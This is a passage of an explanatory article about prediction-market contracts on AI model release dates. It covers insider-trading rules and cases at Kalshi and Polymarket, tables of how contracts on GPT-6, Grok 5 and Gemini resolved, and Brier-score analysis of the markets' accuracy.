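The ban on source agency staff covers every OpenAI employee, even one who knows nothing about the launch, which makes it easy to apply. A Google engineer may trade a contract on an OpenAI release unless they have inside knowledge of OpenAI's plans. The ban on trading with inside information also applies to outsiders, such as a business customer with early access or a journalist who has agreed to hold a story until launch day. An outsider who works out the date from a model name in publicly visible code breaks neither ban.

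Kalshi's rule is broader than the law. Semafor explains that insider trading law is less about fairness than about misappropriation, which means using information that belongs to someone else. An OpenAI employee who trades on a secret launch date misappropriates their employer's information. Someone who overhears the date in a café and has no duty to OpenAI might be trading legally while still breaking Kalshi's rule.

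None of Kalshi's first public insider trading cases involved an AI model. Early in 2026 it banned a former candidate for governor of California and a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. The editor was the first suspected inside trader Kalshi referred to federal authorities. Later, its systems flagged trades by the former congressman George Santos on contracts about the State of the Union address, and it referred that case to the CFTC, according to Hong's *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (2026).

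heise online's *Insider Trading* reports that by late May 2026 Kalshi said it had opened 200 investigations. Its head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, told Semafor that the company clears the vast majority of flagged trades after investigating them. One large bet on strikes against Iran, which people online attributed to a Pentagon insider, came from a confident trader who lost.

### Who can detect an inside trade

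Polymarket's ledger is public, so anyone can spot a suspicious pattern, as Unusual Whales did, but investigators need other evidence to connect a wallet to a person. In the AlphaRaccoon case, the FBI traced cryptocurrency payments. Polymarket says it flagged the account itself and cooperated with the investigation.

Kalshi verifies customers' identities before they can trade, and it says it reports all trades to the CFTC daily, but outsiders can see less there than on Polymarket. The larger number of suspicious AI bets known from Polymarket therefore does not show that Kalshi has fewer insiders.

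Kalshi can identify who bought GPT-6 contracts shortly after noon on September 2, but only OpenAI can say who knew the name by then. Comparing the two lists would help considerably in determining what caused the jump.

### Do insiders make prices better?

Some economists would let insiders trade. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who helped develop prediction markets, told Fortune that "you want them trading", because the markets exist to inform decisions. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, argued in 2025 that his platform gives people a financial incentive to reveal what they know, but Polymarket has since prohibited insider trading.

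The main reply, which Dubach gives in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, is that market makers who keep losing to insiders widen the gap between bid and ask, ordinary traders leave, and the market loses the accuracy it had gained. DeNault defends Kalshi's bans on similar grounds, arguing that people who distrust a market will not use it and that its prices become less accurate without them.

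A simplified example shows how both effects arise. Suppose a contract has an even chance of paying, and one taker in ten knows the outcome while the others buy Yes or No at random. Of the takers who buy Yes, 55% will be right. To break even, a maker must therefore ask 55 cents and, by the same reasoning, bid 45. If four takers in ten know the outcome, the maker must ask 70 and bid 30. Each trade then reveals more, as Hanson wants, but an ordinary buyer pays 70 cents for a contract that is worth 50 to them. If enough of those buyers leave, makers can't recover their losses to informed takers, and they stop posting offers.

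Less than three hours after the jump, the gap between bid and ask on the October GPT-6 contract was only 2 cents. There was little left to learn by that afternoon, though, and traders might react differently if jumps like this became common.

For AI launches, the benefit of inside trading also looks small. The suspicious bets on OpenAI's browser came within 40 hours of the launch, and those on GPT-5.2 within about a week. If that is typical, insiders improve the forecast only shortly before the public learns the answer. A business planning around a new model would gain far more from accurate prices two months ahead, but fewer insiders can know the date then because it may still change. The small improvement in the forecast is also paid for by ordinary traders, who lose money when they take the other side of insiders' bets.

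The CFTC's June 2026 proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, lists a contract's usefulness for aggregating information and its potential threat to market integrity among the factors for deciding whether to prohibit it. But those factors cover only the activities listed in the statute, so they would probably not apply to a contract on GPT-6. The July advisory, in which CFTC staff were concerned about manipulation at each source, is more relevant because an AI company is both the source and the employer of the most likely insiders. Prosecutors do not need a new rule for trades already made, because they charged the Google engineer under the existing Commodity Exchange Act.

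## How the contracts resolved against actual release dates

Kalshi's traders have a mixed record on AI launches. On August 30, 2026, they gave GPT-6 slightly less than a 50% chance of coming out before October 1, and OpenAI released it four days later. In June, they had given Grok 5 an 83% chance of coming out by the same date, and it was still not out in December.

The table compares Kalshi's main contracts with the launches. "Inferred" marks an outcome that follows from the contract's terms and the launch date, and a dash marks a missing figure. The Grok 5 prices come from ClearMarket, and the GPT-6 and Astra prices come from Hari.

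| Model | Deadline | Earlier price of Yes on Kalshi | Release | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 or an equivalent successor to GPT-4 | By June 30, 2024 | – | GPT-4o, May 13, 2024 | Yes, under Kalshi's ruling on GPT-4o |
| GPT-4.5 before GPT-5 | – | – | GPT-4.5, February 27, 2025 | Yes (inferred) |
| GPT-5, announcement only | End of 2024 | – | August 7, 2025 | No (inferred) |
| Gemini 3 | – | – | November 18, 2025 | Yes for any deadline after that day, No for earlier ones (inferred) |
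| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Any up to September 3, 2026 | – | Not out by September 3, 2026 | No (inferred) |
| Grok 4.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Grok 5 | Before July 2026 | 14¢ on June 3 | Not out by December 7, 2026 | No (inferred) |
| Grok 5 | Before October 2026 | 83¢ on June 3 | Not out by December 7, 2026 | No (inferred) |
| Grok 5 | Before 2027 | 87¢ on June 3 | Not out by December 7, 2026 | Still open |
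| GPT-6 | Before July, August and September 2026 | – | September 3, 2026 | No on all three |
| GPT-6 | Before October 2026 | 46¢ on August 30 | September 3, 2026 | Yes (inferred) |
| Astra | Before September 18, 2026 | 73¢ bid on August 31 | September 3, 2026, as GPT-6 Astra | Yes (inferred) |

GPT-6 missed the September contract's deadline by three days, so buyers of Yes lost. It is safe to infer that the October contract resolved Yes, because Notebookcheck reported that by September 4 the rollout had reached even subscribers to Plus, a cheaper plan than Pro. Plus subscribers could use the model in ChatGPT's agent and coding tools, but not in the ordinary chat window.

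### GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on Polymarket

The trading figures here come from Polymarket, not Kalshi. Polymarket had one contract on whether GPT-5 would be out by July 31, 2025, and another on whether it would come out on August 6 exactly. According to Struct, 2,508 people traded about $2 million on the first contract, and 307 people traded $245,000 on the second. Both finished with No at 99.9 cents, and OpenAI released the model on August 7.

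In one of the last trades on the August 6 contract, an account bought 5,000 No contracts for $4,995 to earn $5. The buyer on the other side paid $5 for a chance at $5,000. Trades like this often happen once the outcome is known, because some holders would rather sell at a tiny discount than wait for the payout. They don't show how traders had reacted to OpenAI's hints and to press leaks earlier that summer.

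Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025 (Fortune, 2025), between two of Polymarket's deadlines. The contract on a release by November 15 drew about $5 million and ended at No (Struct counts 3,810 traders). The one for November 22 drew about $4 million, and Struct shows that it ended with Yes at 99.9 cents.

Here too, the closing trades cannot show when the later contract's price began to rise, or whether a hint, a leak or the announcement moved it. The volumes show how much traders will bet on a difference of a few days, but those bets are of little use to someone who wanted to know in August whether Gemini 3 would be released that year.

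### Gemini 3.5 Pro and the promise of June

Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, and Google's *Gemini 3.5* described the larger Pro model as still in development. Pichai said it would arrive in June. eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It's Still Not Here* (2026) reported that Google had missed that date and not set a new one by July 20, and that Bloomberg attributed the delay to the model's weak coding. Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash in mid-August but still had not released 3.5 Pro, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026).

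On September 3, Google's website still listed the Pro model as "coming soon". *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded internal candidates because they did not improve enough on Flash. Anyone who trusted Pichai's June date and bought Yes on a contract with a deadline up to the end of August would have lost.

OpenAI said only that it would release Astra "soon", which was vaguer than Pichai's promise, but it launched Astra two days later. OpenAI had already finished its safety assessment, whereas Google apparently did not yet have a model it was satisfied with. For a trader, a sign that an obstacle to release is gone is probably more useful than a target month, even one from the chief executive.

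### Grok 5

xAI had already missed one target by the time of the June prices. Its plan at the end of 2025 was to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal. On June 3, ClearMarket still showed 3% for a release before April 1, two months after that deadline had passed. This was presumably the price of an old trade.

By then, unlike in May, the prices of the later contracts rose with their deadlines. They were 14 cents for a release before July, 83 cents for one before October and 87 cents for one before 2027. If the 69-point difference between the first two is spread evenly over the third quarter, the implied probability of a release reaches 50% around August 18.

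The ladder's prices for the end of the year were less plausible. Traders gave Grok 5 a 17% chance of missing the October deadline but only a 4% chance of arriving in the fourth quarter. The prices therefore implied that if it missed that deadline, it had only a 4/17 chance, or about 24%, of coming out by the end of December. That is low, because when a launch planned for September slips, it is often by only a few weeks. Perhaps nobody had compared the two prices closely. About $3,200 had traded on the October rung and $2,600 on the 2027 rung.

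On July 8, the company, now called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 instead (Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026)). On August 4, Musk said the company planned to train Grok 5 on all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years, which suggested that a launch was not close. On November 10, he said Grok 5 might need another two or three months. According to 凤凰网, it was still not out on December 7, when several versions of Grok 4.8 were in beta testing.

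The July and October contracts must therefore have resolved to No. The last contract is open until the end of the year, but Musk's November estimate would put the launch between about January 10 and February 10, 2027, shortly after that deadline.

Traders could not have foreseen all of this. Musk did not disclose until December that engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the company's training and inference software from scratch, work that may have been under way in June. Still, 83% was a high price for a model that was already late and had no settled design. In April, Musk had said that two of the seven models then in training would have 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but he had not said which one would become Grok 5.

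### Scoring the prices

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from the outcome:

score = (price − outcome)²,

with the price in dollars and the outcome equal to 1 for Yes and 0 for No. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1. Someone who always gives a 50% chance scores 0.25 every time. Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest, because a person who believes the chance is *p* gets the lowest expected score by stating *p*. That expected score is *p*(1 − *p*), so even an ideal forecaster does not expect to score 0 unless the outcome is certain.

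| Contract and time of the price | Price | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 before October, Kalshi, August 30 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.29 |
| GPT-6 before October, Kalshi, September 2, 11 a.m. | 0.19 | 1 | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 before October, Kalshi, September 2, 3:05 p.m. | 0.88 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Grok 5 before July, Kalshi, June 3 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Grok 5 before October, Kalshi, June 3 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.69 |

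The three GPT-6 scores come from the same contract within four days, so the score depends largely on when the price is taken. Prices are easy to get right shortly before a launch and even easier afterward. Polymarket's closing price of 99.9 cents on GPT-5 gives a score of 0.000001, which doesn't demonstrate forecasting skill. An exchange could make its average look excellent just by including many late prices.

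Scoring more contracts on the same model does not help much either. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra decided all four open GPT-6 contracts at once. Scoring the other three at their prices on the afternoon of September 2 would add three more scores below 0.02, all for the same correct guess. Grok 5's delay, by contrast, has already produced one very bad score, and if the model does not come out by the end of December, the 87-cent price will add another of 0.76.

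Kalshi also chooses which deadlines to list and when to list them. A contract listed just before an expected launch, like the one on GPT-6 with a September 16 deadline, tests something different from one listed six months ahead.

Luck matters a great deal with so few launches. Even if Kalshi's prices were perfectly calibrated, meaning that events priced at 83 cents happened 83% of the time, about one such contract in six would still score 0.69. If events at this price happened only half the time, the Grok 5 miss would be about three times as likely as under perfect calibration (0.50 divided by 0.17), so it is weak evidence of overconfidence.

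A real test needs many separate launches. Suppose we want to know whether events priced at 80 cents happen 80% of the time or only 65%. With *n* independent launches, the standard error of the observed frequency is √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*), so it takes about 28 launches to bring it down to 7.5 points, half the gap between those two rates. The table of resolutions covers only seven named models, and few of them have a usable early price.

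The same formula can score forecasts from Hari's panel of AI models. On September 2, the panel's median forecast for a GPT-6 release before October was 32%, which scores 0.46, between the scores for Kalshi's morning and afternoon prices. For an Astra release before September 18, the panel's 66.5% forecast scores 0.11, while Kalshi's afternoon price of about 97.5 cents scores less than 0.001.

### Trading volume and accuracy

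By June 3, traders had put $3,884 into Kalshi's contract on a Grok 5 release before July 1 and $50,727 into Polymarket's equivalent, about 13 times as much, according to ClearMarket's *xAI Grok 5 release before Jul 1 2026* (2026). Over the previous day, they had put in $263 on Kalshi and $1,755 on Polymarket. On the morning of June 3, the price was 16% on Kalshi and 11% on Polymarket. ClearMarket attributed Kalshi's higher price to thin trading.

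If both quotes had been available, a trader could have bought No on Kalshi for 84 cents and Yes on Polymarket for 11 cents, a total of 95 cents for a pair that would have paid a dollar as long as the platforms agreed on the outcome. But Kalshi's trading volume was so low that a trader could hardly have bought enough to make the effort worthwhile. Polymarket's price was closer to the outcome, but this is weak evidence of better forecasting, because the lower of two forecasts always scores better when the answer is No.

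The comparison is less clear for GPT-6. About 602,000 contracts had traded on Kalshi's seven rungs by September 2, including 214,485 on the October rung. Each contract costs a dollar or less, so buyers paid less than $602,000 in total. On Polymarket, a single contract on a release by June 30 had drawn $124,322 from 687 traders (Struct's *Will GPT-6 be released by June 30, 2026?*). Both sums are far above the $19,128 that traded on Kalshi's GPT-4.5 contract in 2024.

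The largest known sums are Polymarket's $5 million and $4 million on Gemini 3, and the nearly $10 million that The Information reported was bet on OpenAI's latest model in one week. The Information's figure does not separate Kalshi from Polymarket. Struct's figures may be double the true amounts, because it lists the buyer and seller of each trade on separate lines and its totals may count both. Even if halved, Polymarket's volume on Gemini 3 would be hundreds of times what Kalshi's whole Grok 5 ladder had drawn by June.

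More trading should make prices harder to distort and quicker to correct, but it does not guarantee a good forecast. In June 2026, both platforms gave Spencer Pratt, a reality-TV personality, about a 75% chance of advancing from the Los Angeles mayoral primary, and he finished third. Fortune (2026) lists this among several elections that prediction markets mispriced. But events with a 75% chance should fail to happen one time in four, so establishing mispricing requires counting the forecasts that came true as well as the misses.

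Bürgi and colleagues' broad study of Kalshi's accuracy avoids that problem by including every outcome, but it covers only the last ten days before each market closed, and the 83% on Grok 5 came almost four months before the deadline. A fair test of release-date contracts would take one price per model at a fixed distance from the deadline, say 90 days, and compare it with a simple rule, such as assuming the company will meet its own target. That rule would have failed for both Gemini 3.5 Pro and Grok 5, so traders would not need to be very accurate to beat it.
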